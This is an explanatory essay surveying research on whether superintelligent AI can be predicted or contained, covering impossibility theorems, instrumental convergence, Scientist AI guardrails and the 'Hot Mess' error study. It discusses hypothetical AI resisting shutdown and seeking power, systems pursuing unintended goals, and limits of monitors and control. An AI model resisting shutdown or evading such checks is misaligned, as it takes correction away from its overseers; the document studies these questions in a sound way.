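The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the chess argument into a proof by contradiction. Assume that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence. That person can then make the same decisions, and is therefore as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the assumption must be false. (Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, a result about what programs can determine about other programs, but this proof doesn't rely on it.)

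The proof shows only that any unaided person would fail to predict at least some of a superintelligence's decisions. The contradiction depends on "accurately" meaning that the person can predict *every* decision, since someone who predicted most of them might still be less intelligent. The proof would hold even if people could foresee 999 out of every 1,000 decisions. Yampolskiy describes the limit as an inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and he accepts that statistical forecasts could still do better than chance.

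The proof also does not apply to simple domains. A person can predict perfect play in tic-tac-toe without matching a superintelligence's general intelligence. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, acknowledges that people can check a tic-tac-toe program line by line and control it fully.

Tools are a more important exception. If a person predicts the system's decisions with the help of a powerful computer, it follows at most that the person and the computer together are as smart as the system. *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017) describes a working example from chess, a model that gives a probability to every legal move a player might make. It uses the values that strong chess programs assign to the moves, along with a profile of the player's skill. The person using the model could be a poor player. An expanded version fitted the data 5 to 50 times more sharply, but it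 sometimes gave almost no chance to moves that players then made. The programs behind the model are also at least as good at chess as the players it predicts, an advantage that people might lack when predicting a superintelligence.

The proof doesn't establish how much unpredictability to expect. Yampolskiy suggests measuring it by Bayesian surprise, which is how much an event changes the observer's beliefs. A coin toss is unpredictable but has little Bayesian surprise, because the observer learns almost nothing about the coin from the result. A strong and unexpected chess move has more, since it changes what the observer thinks about the whole position. Yampolskiy proposes, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence, but he doesn't derive this from the proof.

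Sutskever made a similar claim in December 2024, when he accepted an award at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. He said of future AI, "The more it reasons, the more unpredictable it becomes" (Dastin, 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*, Reuters). He said the best chess programs are unpredictable even to the best human players. Dastin gives another example, AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee, which baffled experts.

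Chess and Go support Sutskever's claim, but arithmetic is a counterexample. A child who has just started on multiplication might give almost any answer to 17 times 24, but one who reasons more carefully will answer 408, and so will a superintelligence whose goal is to answer correctly. More reasoning makes a system easier to predict when the observer can also find the best answer, and harder when the observer can't. The claim therefore fits a superintelligence better than a homework assistant, since a superintelligence would be most useful on problems that people have failed to solve.

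### Could someone run the program by hand?

A reader who commented on Arbital's article objected that a person with enough paper could work through every step of Deep Blue's program and arrive at the same move. In that sense, people can do whatever a computer can do, just much more slowly. The reader concluded that Vinge's Principle applies to Deep Blue only if there is a time limit.

A person could probably predict Deep Blue's moves by repeating its calculations, but each prediction would take centuries. EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* puts the speed of the 1996 machine at over 100 million moves a second. A person examining one move a second without stopping would need more than three years to reproduce one second of that work. If the machine thought for three minutes, as is normal in tournament chess, the person would need about 570 years to predict a single move and almost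 23,000 years for a game of 40. The predictions would come too late to help an opponent or anyone who has to decide whether to allow the move.

The person with the paper would also not be using much intelligence. Anyone who can follow instructions could find the right move without knowing how to play chess or why the move was right. This is a form of machine aid in which a human serves as the machine.

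A faster method is to run a second copy of the program and see what it does. This works well for chess, but a superintelligence acting in the world would respond to events, and the copy could match its decisions only if someone supplied the same events in advance. The copy would also be a superintelligence, so people worried about what the original might do would have the same worry about the copy.

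Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a simpler tool could predict a superintelligence's decisions either. They assume that no intelligent system can be certain how its deliberation will end before it has deliberated. If a fairly simple program could predict with certainty whether the system's decisions would be safe, a highly intelligent system could run that program on itself and learn the relevant results of its deliberation without deliberating. This contradicts the assumption, so no such program can exist.

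The argument's weakest point is its starting assumption, which the paper defends as intuitively plausible but does not prove. The assumption is plausible for close decisions. A host choosing between pasta and ratatouille may not know which he will serve until he has thought about it, but he can be quite sure beforehand that he won't poison his guests. If intelligent systems can know such broad facts about their own future choices, a simple program might be able to predict them too. So the argument is more convincing about detailed choices than about the broad limits that safety rules usually concern.

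### Strategies that nobody would think of

An observer who can't predict which move a chess system will choose can still list all the possible moves. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) deals with agents whose options people can't list. An agent is "cognitively uncontainable" for people when they can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds, and so can't say precisely what it can and can't do.

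Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain as well as the agent. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, because the novice can't imagine everything it might do there. The same program is easy to contain in the wider world, because the novice knows it won't knock the pieces over. The serious case would be a system that people could not contain in the real world, where the options include new inventions and ways of influencing people.

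Yudkowsky distinguishes a stronger form of unpredictability, in which the agent knows facts that people don't and uses them in strategies that people wouldn't recognize as good even if they saw them in advance. He asks how someone from the 11th century would react to modern ways of cooling a house. They might well understand a scheme to run cold river water over the walls, but they wouldn't understand a drawing of an air conditioner, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects the temperature of a gas. More time to consider designs wouldn't help, since they could see the right one and reject it.

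The difference matters when reviewing a system's plans before it carries them out. A reviewer who failed to think of a good plan can still approve it when someone proposes it. But the 11th-century householder can't tell a drawing of an air conditioner from a similar drawing of something dangerous, and so has no basis for approving the first or rejecting the second.

It is uncertain how often a superintelligence would find strategies of this kind, and Yampolskiy quotes arguments on both sides. People in the 10th century could not have anticipated 20th-century technology, although they had the same kind of brain, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to know everything relevant. On the other hand, people understand some domains very well. Chemists, for example, can be confident that no combination of ordinary reagents will turn lead into gold, however clever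 the person mixing them. Such surprises therefore seem more likely in poorly understood fields, such as human psychology.

### Approving a successor

Whoever decides to switch the system on faces the same difficulty. If designers can't know what a smarter system will do, they have to approve it on the basis of how it works. Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI alignment, included this problem in their research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They call the study of how to reason reliably about agents more intelligent than the reasoner "Vingean reflection".

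Such reasoning has to hold for any action the system might take, without specifying which. A chess programmer can't say which move the program will make on turn 23, but can prove that whatever move it makes will be legal and will be the one its search scored highest. Arbital's version of the rule is that a successor's actions should appear only inside a quantifier, the logician's term for a phrase such as "for every move".

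These proofs are useful, but programmers can't prove in the same way that every move will be good, which matters most. That would require an independent method of judging moves that is at least as strong as the program. Legality is easy to define in chess, but its equivalent is much harder to define for a system that runs a company or designs medicines, where a decision can be legal and still be disastrous.

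The problem repeats if AI systems design their own successors, as in Good's intelligence explosion. Each generation would have to approve a more intelligent one without knowing what it would do, and the human designers would have examined only the first of these approvals. Small weaknesses in the method could add up. If each approval had an independent 99% chance of being sound, the chance that 50 in a row were sound would be only about 61%.

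### Skill, error and unintended goals

A system may surprise people because it is more skilful than they are, because it has made a mistake, or because it is pursuing a goal they didn't intend, so a surprising decision isn't always a sign of great intelligence.

Kasparov may have mistaken a computer's error for skill in 1997. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* reports, citing one of Deep Blue's designers, that a glitch in the first game of the rematch stopped the machine from selecting any of the moves it had analysed, so it played a random one. Kasparov won the game, but he took the move for deep strategy and was supposedly so shaken that he never recovered his composure. The part about his state of mind is speculation, but the mistake would have been easy to make.

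Whether it was also reasonable to assume hidden skill depends on how often the program goes wrong, which nobody knows for a new system. Suppose, as before, that a strong program makes a good move that looks like a blunder on one turn in 20, and that a bug produces a real blunder on one turn in 1,000. In 1,000 turns there will be about 50 strange good moves and one bad one, so an observer who assumes hidden skill behind every strange move will be right 98% of the time. If the bug instead produces a blunder on one turn in 20, the same observer will be right only half the time.

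Yudkowsky had written most of his 2016 article while AlphaGo was winning, but the program then played strangely and lost the fourth game. The loss made him more cautious, and he added that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", making many moves that only looked stupid and a few that really were. He thought his argument still applied to chess programs, which by then had been far stronger than people for years, without obvious flaws.

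A system with an unintended goal can surprise people without making a mistake or being very intelligent. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a genetic algorithm, a program that varies designs and keeps the ones that score best, had to design an oscillator. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. It passed the test but wasn't what anyone had wanted. The algorithm wasn't smarter than the engineers, but as Yudkowsky notes in his article on uncontainability, a less competent system can surprise people by searching among options they would never have considered.

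Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a hypothetical robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. The robot has learned to prefer red ground, but its designers think it has learned to solve mazes. When it is outside and has access to red paint, it starts painting the ground red.

| Source of surprise | Example | Likely result for the people who set the task | Likely effect of a more capable system |
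|---|---|---|---|
| Greater skill | A winning chess move that looks like a blunder | Good | More surprises, with better results |
| Plain error | Deep Blue's random move | Bad, or good only by luck | Fewer surprises |
| Unintended goal | The robot with the red paint | Bad, although the system gets what it was pursuing | Worse results that are harder to stop |

An observer who sees one strange decision may be unable to tell which of these it is. Watching for longer can help, because errors tend to scatter while an unintended goal keeps pushing events in the same direction. The robot, for example, would keep painting until somebody stopped it or the paint ran out. The share-price reasoning is dangerous here because it leads an observer to trust a strange move on the assumption that the system must have seen something. The observer may be right about that, but the move may be excellent for a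 purpose they would never have agreed to.

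## What can still be predicted, and what do the impossibility theorems show?

Yampolskiy's proof concerned people working without tools. Some computer scientists make the stronger claim that no program could reliably check whether a superintelligence will do harm. This claim rests on undisputed theorems from the 1930s and 1950s, but it is less clear how much we can conclude from them about superintelligence.

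### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. A program that counts to ten will stop, while one that counts upwards from one until it reaches a negative number never will. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish.

Suppose someone had written such a checker. A programmer could then write a program that feeds its own code to the checker and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program loops for ever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run for ever. The checker is therefore wrong about this program. Questions like this are undecidable, which means that no single program can answer them correctly in every case.

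In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any such question whose answer is yes for some programs and no for others. It doesn't cover questions about how the code is written, such as whether it is longer than a page. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to alignment, on the grounds that safety depends on what a system does and not on its source code.

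A two-line program is enough to link the halting problem to harm. The first line runs a harmless program, P, and the second does something terrible, such as opening a dam's floodgates. The computer reaches the second line only if P finishes, so the whole program is harmful exactly when P halts. Anyone with a perfect harm checker could therefore use it to find out whether any given P halts. Nobody can do that for every P, so a perfect harm checker is impossible.

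*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example in which P searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have suspected since the 18th century that no such number exists, but they haven't proved it. If they are right, P never finishes and the two-line program is safe. Pérez-Acle's test run got past two million without finding one, but the next number might be the exception. Watching a program will eventually reveal any harm it does, but an uneventful run can't prove that it will stay harmless.

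### From any program to a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this argument to superintelligence. To contain a machine perfectly, its controllers would have to stop it whenever it was going to harm people and leave it alone otherwise, so they would need the harm checker. The researchers assumed that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world. The checker would therefore have to work for every program the machine might run, including the two-line one, and no checker can do that. The title of the Max Planck Society's press article on the research, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, is much stronger than the theorem.

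A few weeks later, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research group at Cambridge, replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER objected that the theorem rules out a checker for every possible program, whereas engineers need to check a particular one. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is easy to predict, and engineers have proved much larger programs correct, including an operating system.

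Alfonseca and colleagues' assumption is meant to close this gap. If a particular machine will run whatever program its input contains, no checker can be right about that machine for every input. But a laptop can run any program, and so can a person with a pencil and enough paper, and it doesn't follow that either will run every program it is given. CSER argues that engineers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that a system which ran them for no reason would hardly deserve to be called superintelligent. That seems right, but it is less reassuring about a system that writes and runs new code as part of its job, because the people who approve the system won't have examined that code.

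Another difficulty is that the theorem applies to trivial software as much as to a superintelligence. The two-line program has no intelligence, and even a superintelligence couldn't write a perfect harm checker. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't lead to a nuclear war, yet people open apps all day. They doubt that people could have the same practical confidence about a superintelligence. They may well be right, but undecidability can't be the reason, because it applies to both. The reason would have to be something that distinguishes a superintelligence from a phone app, such as Vinge's Principle.

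### Time limits, proofs and programs that stop

A deadline makes the question decidable. People can always find out whether a program will do harm within an hour by running it in isolation for an hour. However, Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must sometimes take about as long as the program itself. The proof uses the same trick as before. A program runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict that leaves the program time to act before the deadline is wrong. He wrote programs of this kind against eight checkers, and only the one that ran each program for the full time was always right.

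Real computers have limited memory, but that doesn't make them much easier to predict. A machine with limited memory must eventually repeat itself or stop, so in principle people can answer any question about its behavior by waiting. That wait can be too long to be practical, though, because even 300 bits of memory, enough for about half a line of text, can be in more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

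Programs that defeat a checker seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, and about 1.6% of them were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test of only the first 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones, while a test of 32 steps missed 0.2% and a test of 128 steps missed none. These results are encouraging for people who check ordinary software, but they are much weaker evidence about a superintelligence, partly because the programs were tiny and partly because a superintelligence could deliberately write programs that defeat a checker, which random generation almost never produces.

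Another option is to accept only programs that come with a proof of safety that a computer can check, instead of trying to judge every program. One part of the Linux operating system works in a similar way, by refusing any add-on that it can't show to be safe. It inevitably refuses some safe add-ons too, but this matters little because the programmer can rewrite them. To use this method on a system that designs medicines, people would first need a precise definition of "safe", as designers do when they approve a successor.

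*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems that always stop. Many systems already do this in part, because a standard neural network performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications for each input and then produces an output. In principle, people could check its behaviour on every possible input, although an input of only 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values. A method that needs less computation is to have a second program check each output and replace any bad one with a harmless default. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing this second program is the hard part.

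The guarantee of stopping can disappear when someone puts the network in a loop. An AI agent runs a model, acts on the output, feeds the result back in and runs the model again, so it may continue indefinitely even though each run stops. One remedy is a counter that ends the process after a set number of rounds. Another is to give the system a score that falls over time, so that it eventually does better by finishing. Unlike the counter, this works only if the system is actually trying to maximize the score.

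Stopping also doesn't make a program safe, since the program can do a lot of harm in its first second. Melo and colleagues claim only that stopping makes alignment possible to check, and the check may still take far too long to be practical.

### Predicting less in order to predict better

A system can also be hard to predict because there is no quick way to work out what it will do. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system "computationally irreducible" if the only way to find its state after a million steps is to work through all million. An idealized planet on a circular orbit is reducible, because an astronomer can calculate its position in a thousand years directly from a formula. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues that any sufficiently powerful AI system will be irreducible and therefore unpredictable.

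The "therefore" is premature, because people may be able to predict an irreducible system in less detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this on cellular automata, the simplest of which are rows of black or white cells. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new colour based on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns one of two colours to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Some of them produce patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and searched for a rule that correctly described the blocks alone. They found one for 240 of the 256 rules.

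Rule 146, for instance, looks random cell by cell. But an observer can group the cells in threes and count a block as black only when all three cells are black. The blocks then follow a simple rule: a block stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. Large black regions therefore shrink steadily from both ends until they vanish, and the observer can predict when a region will be gone without knowing what the individual cells will do.

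This result is modest. Nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Only rule 110, of the 256 rules, had such a proof, and Israeli and Goldenfeld's simple description of it amounts to the correct but hardly useful prediction that a certain five-cell pattern never appears after the start.

Air is a better example of a useful prediction. As *Prediction* (2010) points out, an office contains roughly 10²⁵ molecules, and nobody can predict the path of any of them beyond a few collisions. People can still predict the room's temperature and pressure, because the movements of so many molecules average out. Forecasting the result of Deep Blue's game without forecasting its moves is similar, except that the moves don't average out. Deep Blue chooses all of them to help it win, so an observer who doesn't know that aim can't tell what result they will lead to.

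### Behind the opaque wall

Vinge's claim went further than any of these theorems. In his 1993 essay, he wrote that science-fiction writers faced "an opaque wall across the future" because they could not extrapolate past the arrival of superhuman minds. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson collected responses to this idea from several writers, some of whom thought the wall was imaginary.

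Bostrom pointed out that this is a strong claim, because it implies that knowledge of the world after superintelligence is impossible to get, not just that we lack it today. If that were true, trying to make the arrival of superintelligence go well would be pointless, since nobody could tell which present actions would help. He thought he could already predict that a superintelligence would probably spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that if there were several competing ones, economic theory would explain part of their behaviour.

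His main answer concerned goals. People will build the first superintelligence, so unless they make a serious mistake, it will have the values they give it. It will then use its great abilities to make the world fit those values. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only purpose is to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. An observer who knows this can't say how it will go about the work, but can be fairly sure that there will be a lot of benches. (Some goals are less informative. Nobody knows what the universe would look like if a superintelligence arranged it to contain as much pleasure as possible.)

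This answer depends on the builders avoiding the mistake. Bostrom later devoted much of his 2014 book to how easily they might make it.

The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that predicting something doesn't require certainty. Before the 1996 US presidential election, nobody knew that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but there were good reasons to think it very likely. Nielsen also suggested using physics to rule things out. For example, a superintelligence almost certainly couldn't send signals faster than light or build a machine that copies unknown quantum states. Physicists discovered the limit on copying in 1982, using only facts known since the 1920s. People can therefore learn some of the limits of a future technology before anyone invents it.

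Predictions based on physical limits are the most reliable ones available because they hold whatever a system's goals are. But they leave many questions unanswered. For example, knowing that an AI system can't send messages faster than light does little to help a regulator decide whether to let it run a bank.

### What a superintelligence couldn't foresee

A superintelligence, too, would have trouble predicting chaotic physical systems, where small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially into large errors in the forecast. If the error in a weather forecast grows tenfold every three days, a superintelligence that measured the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately than we do would gain only nine extra days of useful forecasts. Measuring it a million times more accurately would gain 18 days.

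AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives the example of pinball, where no player, however intelligent, can predict where the ball will come down once it has bounced more than a few times. A machine could still beat people at pinball, but only by reacting faster or keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. The article also dismisses stories in which an AI system takes over the world by saying one carefully chosen sentence to its operator and setting off a long chain of events, because some event in the chain will depend on something chaotic.

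However, chaos is much less of an obstacle to an agent that can keep correcting its course. A sailor can't predict the gusts of wind on a voyage but can still reach the harbour. Long-range statistics also remain predictable, so people know that July will be warmer than January without knowing the weather on July 9.

AI Impacts suggests that human brains are partly chaotic, and that a superintelligence might therefore be unable to manipulate people by simulating them neuron by neuron. This claim is more speculative, since researchers find it hard to tell chaos in the brain from noise. Such a limit would also offer limited protection, because advertisers and fraudsters already influence people without simulating their brains.

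Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman similarly argue that intelligence helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. These data can't settle the question, because voters and company boards also choose leaders for other qualities, such as charisma. Barak and Edelman conclude that people assisted by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence, which AI Impacts doubts.

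Chaos makes a superintelligence less powerful, but it also makes the future harder for everyone else to predict. We can be 99% sure that Deep Blue will beat a much weaker player because chess consistently rewards skill. If the two competed at forecasting next month's weather, the result would be much closer to a coin toss.

### Can we predict what it does without knowing its goal?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. If it is true, people could predict some of a superintelligence's behaviour without knowing its final goals.

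In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro considered a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. He argued that, unless its designers take precautions, the robot will resist being switched off, because it can't play chess while it is off, and will try to acquire more computers, because they would help it find better moves. Survival and wealth are useful for chess even though nobody gave the robot a desire for them, and they are also useful for curing cancer or making park benches. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom listed several such means, including self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and gaining resources.

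Alexander Turner and colleagues tested a version of this idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They defined a position's power as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average across many possible goals. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it optimal to move towards positions that keep more options open.

Suppose a robot can go left, where somebody will switch it off, or right, where it can choose among three other outcomes. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one the robot values most, going right is best for three goals out of four. With 99 outcomes on the right, it is best for 99 goals out of 100. This result doesn't require the robot to have a special aversion to being switched off, because that is just one of the possible outcomes.

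The result depends on counting every goal equally, and developers don't pick goals at random. If they trained a thousand robots and 900 of them cared most about obeying a request to stop, most would go left. The theorem also describes agents that always make the best choice for their goals, which real systems don't. Turner has since warned against treating the theorems as forecasts of how trained AI systems will behave.

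The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found less convergence than Bostrom had, even granting that goals are random. *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) uses decision theory to work out which choices rational agents with randomly selected desires would tend to favour. Gallow found that they would tend to leave less to chance, preserve their existing desires and keep more choices available later. He found no similar tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as gaining resources, and concluded that the argument only weakly supports the prediction of catastrophe.

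David Thorstad, also a philosopher, focuses on how much power an agent would seek. Even if almost every agent would find *some* power useful, it doesn't follow that almost every agent would seek enough to disempower humanity. Most people would like more money, for instance, but few rob banks. *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* argues that the leading theorems don't establish the stronger claim. A defender of instrumental convergence could reply that conscience and the police hold people back, and that a superintelligence might have no conscience and little reason to fear the police. That reply is fair, but it relies on further claims about the system's goals and circumstances, which the theorems were supposed to make unnecessary.

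Instrumental convergence therefore supports a fairly weak prediction. An agent with ambitious, long-term goals will probably prefer to keep its options open, other things being equal, so there is good reason not to assume that it will let people switch it off. The prediction doesn't cover how hard the agent would resist, or whether a particular system has such goals.

### Building systems that are easier to predict

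Some researchers would prefer to avoid the problem by building a different kind of system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler proposed getting the benefits of superintelligence from a large collection of AI services. Each service would do one bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a bridge, within a limited budget and time. Some would even develop better services. Together, the services could outperform people at almost everything, although no single one would have long-term plans for the world. Each service would be easier to predict because people would know its task and could test it on many similar ones.

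The main objection to Drexler's plan is that agents are often more useful than separate services. A customer who wants a bridge may prefer to pay for one system that does everything than to coordinate separate services for the design, the permits and the steel order. Someone can also turn a set of services into an agent by connecting them in a loop, as in the networks Melo and colleagues describe. The plan could work technically and still fail commercially, and companies are already selling AI agents.

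*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes removing the goals altogether. Its "Scientist AI" would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to account for the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities, such as a 3% chance that a new drug causes liver damage. The Scientist AI would also serve as a guardrail for AI agents, by estimating how likely each proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if that probability exceeds a chosen limit.

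The choice of limit would matter a great deal. If the guardrail allowed any action with less than a one-in-10,000 chance of serious harm, an agent that took 10,000 independent actions, each with a risk just under that limit, would have about a 63% chance of causing serious harm at least once. The guardrail would also probably need to be about as capable as the agent it checked.

Critics of Scientist AI mainly object that a system without goals might not stay that way. Anyone could ask it which action is most likely to make them rich, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. The user and the system would together form an agent, with the user supplying the goal. Bengio and colleagues' design might make the system itself safer, but people could still use it this way unless somebody also controlled access to it.

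Both proposals would make it less important to know a powerful agent's goals, but neither avoids the question completely. Someone would still have to establish that a bridge-designing service is only trying to design bridges, or that Scientist AI isn't trying to achieve anything. They would again have to infer this largely from past behaviour and could be wrong.

A mistake about the goal is especially serious when the system is very capable. Suppose an observer is 99% sure Deep Blue will beat an amateur, but somebody has secretly changed the program's goal to losing. The observer is still right about Deep Blue's ability, but that ability makes the forecast almost certain to fail.

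## What have existing AI systems shown about surprising decisions?

Nobody can observe a superintelligence, so evidence about its decisions has to come from weaker systems. These have already surprised people with their skill, their errors and their pursuit of goals nobody intended.

### AlphaGo's move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo won its second game against Lee Sedol after playing a move, known as move 37, that professionals would hardly have considered. DeepMind's post on the match, published by Google, gave the chance of a human playing that move as 1 in 10,000.

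That number measures how unlikely a human was to play the move, not how good it was. Most moves that professionals almost never play are rare because they are bad. The number also applies to one specific move, and people play some move this unlikely more often than once in 10,000 turns. Over 300 points on the board were still empty, and if 300 of them each had a 1-in-10,000 chance, a human would choose one of them on about 3% of turns. DeepMind gave the same odds for Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game, which he won, so a weaker player can also surprise a stronger one.

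AlphaGo's Move 37 is good evidence that skill produces surprises, and there is no obvious reason for this to stop at higher levels of skill. But people could tell that the move was skilful because AlphaGo won the game a few hours later. If a superintelligence redesigned a pension system, it might take 40 years to find out whether an odd-looking rule was brilliant or a mistake, and people might still disagree about what counts as success.

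### Can people learn what the machine knows?

Some surprises make sense once an expert has studied them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for new chess ideas in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing itself rather than from human games. They searched its neural network for patterns of activity associated with the plans it chose. They kept only the patterns that contained something absent from human games and that a second AI program could learn from examples.

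Four grandmasters then tried to learn these ideas. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages come from only 12 or 16 puzzles per grandmaster at each stage, so the fourth grandmaster's improvement amounts to a single puzzle. Together, the four went from about 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's analysis, so some of the gain may come from practice or from easier puzzles in the last stage.

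One of the ideas was to improve one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one line of play, AlphaZero gave up its queen, the most powerful piece, for a knight and a bishop, and then continued developing its position. The grandmaster who studied this idea solved none of its four puzzles before the training and two of four afterwards. Another idea was to gain space on the board despite having fewer pieces or pawns. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of these puzzles before the training, but rejected its move in a new one afterwards.

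The study shows that the best human players can learn at least some of a superhuman program's ideas. It doesn't show what share they could learn, because the researchers had already discarded the ideas that a second program couldn't learn. After the training, the grandmasters still missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves, so understanding its past decisions didn't let them reliably predict new ones.

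The grandmasters had known the rules of the game since childhood, so they could understand the moves once they saw them, just as the 11th-century householder could understand the scheme to run river water over the walls. A superintelligence working in biology or finance might rely on facts its reviewers had never learned, like the physics behind the air conditioner, which the householder didn't know.

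### Do harder problems lead to more scattered errors?

People can learn to expect mistakes that a system makes consistently. Inconsistent mistakes are harder to predict individually, but they are less likely to add up to the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving AI models the same task many times and splitting the errors into two parts:

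error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers spread around their average. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has an average squared error of 100, all from bias. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance because the average answer is right. A third model that answers 100 half the time and 120 the other half has an average squared error of 200, half from bias and half from variance. The researchers call the share from variance "error incoherence", which is 0 for the first model, 1 for the second and 0.5 for the third.

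The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of models of different sizes. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question.

Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more thought, which could have explained this, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half was about as accurate as the shorter half, but its errors were clearly more scattered.

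This comparison also has another possible explanation. A short argument may be able to support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long one can support any of them. In that case the scatter would come partly from the question and be weaker evidence about the models. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern among agents that had failed a test of waiting instead of eating. Agents whose explanations had the fewest reasoning words contradicted themselves 0.43% of the time, compared with 1.89% for those with the most. But the correlation was very weak, at 0.04. The test also counted agents as contradicting themselves if they made a case both for eating and for waiting, as anyone might when weighing a decision.

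Larger models didn't consistently make more coherent errors. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes at every level of difficulty. Their errors were less scattered on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were as scattered as those of smaller models or slightly more so, although this last trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained very small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks' size increased, their bias (consistent error) fell faster than their variance (inconsistent error), so they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

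Averaging several attempts reduces random errors but leaves bias unchanged. The average of 32 independent answers has about 1/32 the variance of a single answer. This works for questions with numerical answers, but it can't undo a transfer of a company's money that an agent has already made.

### What "incoherent" leaves out

Critics objected most strongly to the word "incoherence." RobertM's post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that error incoherence is a ratio and doesn't measure how often a system fails. If the correct answer were 100, and a model's answers varied between 99.99 and 100.01 but averaged exactly 100, its error incoherence would be 1, the highest possible value. A superintelligence that almost never made a mistake could get the same score, though nobody would ordinarily call it a hot mess.

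Hägele and colleagues accepted part of this criticism. In their replies to *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, they agreed that the term had confused people and that they had overstated some of the implications, especially for superintelligence. Their revised summary refers to "error incoherence" and describes the link with model size as inconsistent. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that errors can scatter for several reasons that need different remedies.

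RobertM thought that experiments on small models revealed almost nothing about superintelligence, and the researchers did not concede this point. One of them replied that measurements of how errors change with scale have often held from toy systems up to intelligent ones, and are a better guide than thought experiments. That is true of total error, which has followed smooth trends over a huge range of model sizes. But the split between bias and variance has no such record, and within a single family of models it moved in different directions for easy and hard questions. RobertM therefore has the stronger argument here. The finding about long reasoning is more robust, but it describes models from the summer of 2025, and companies have strong commercial reasons to make agents more reliable over long tasks.

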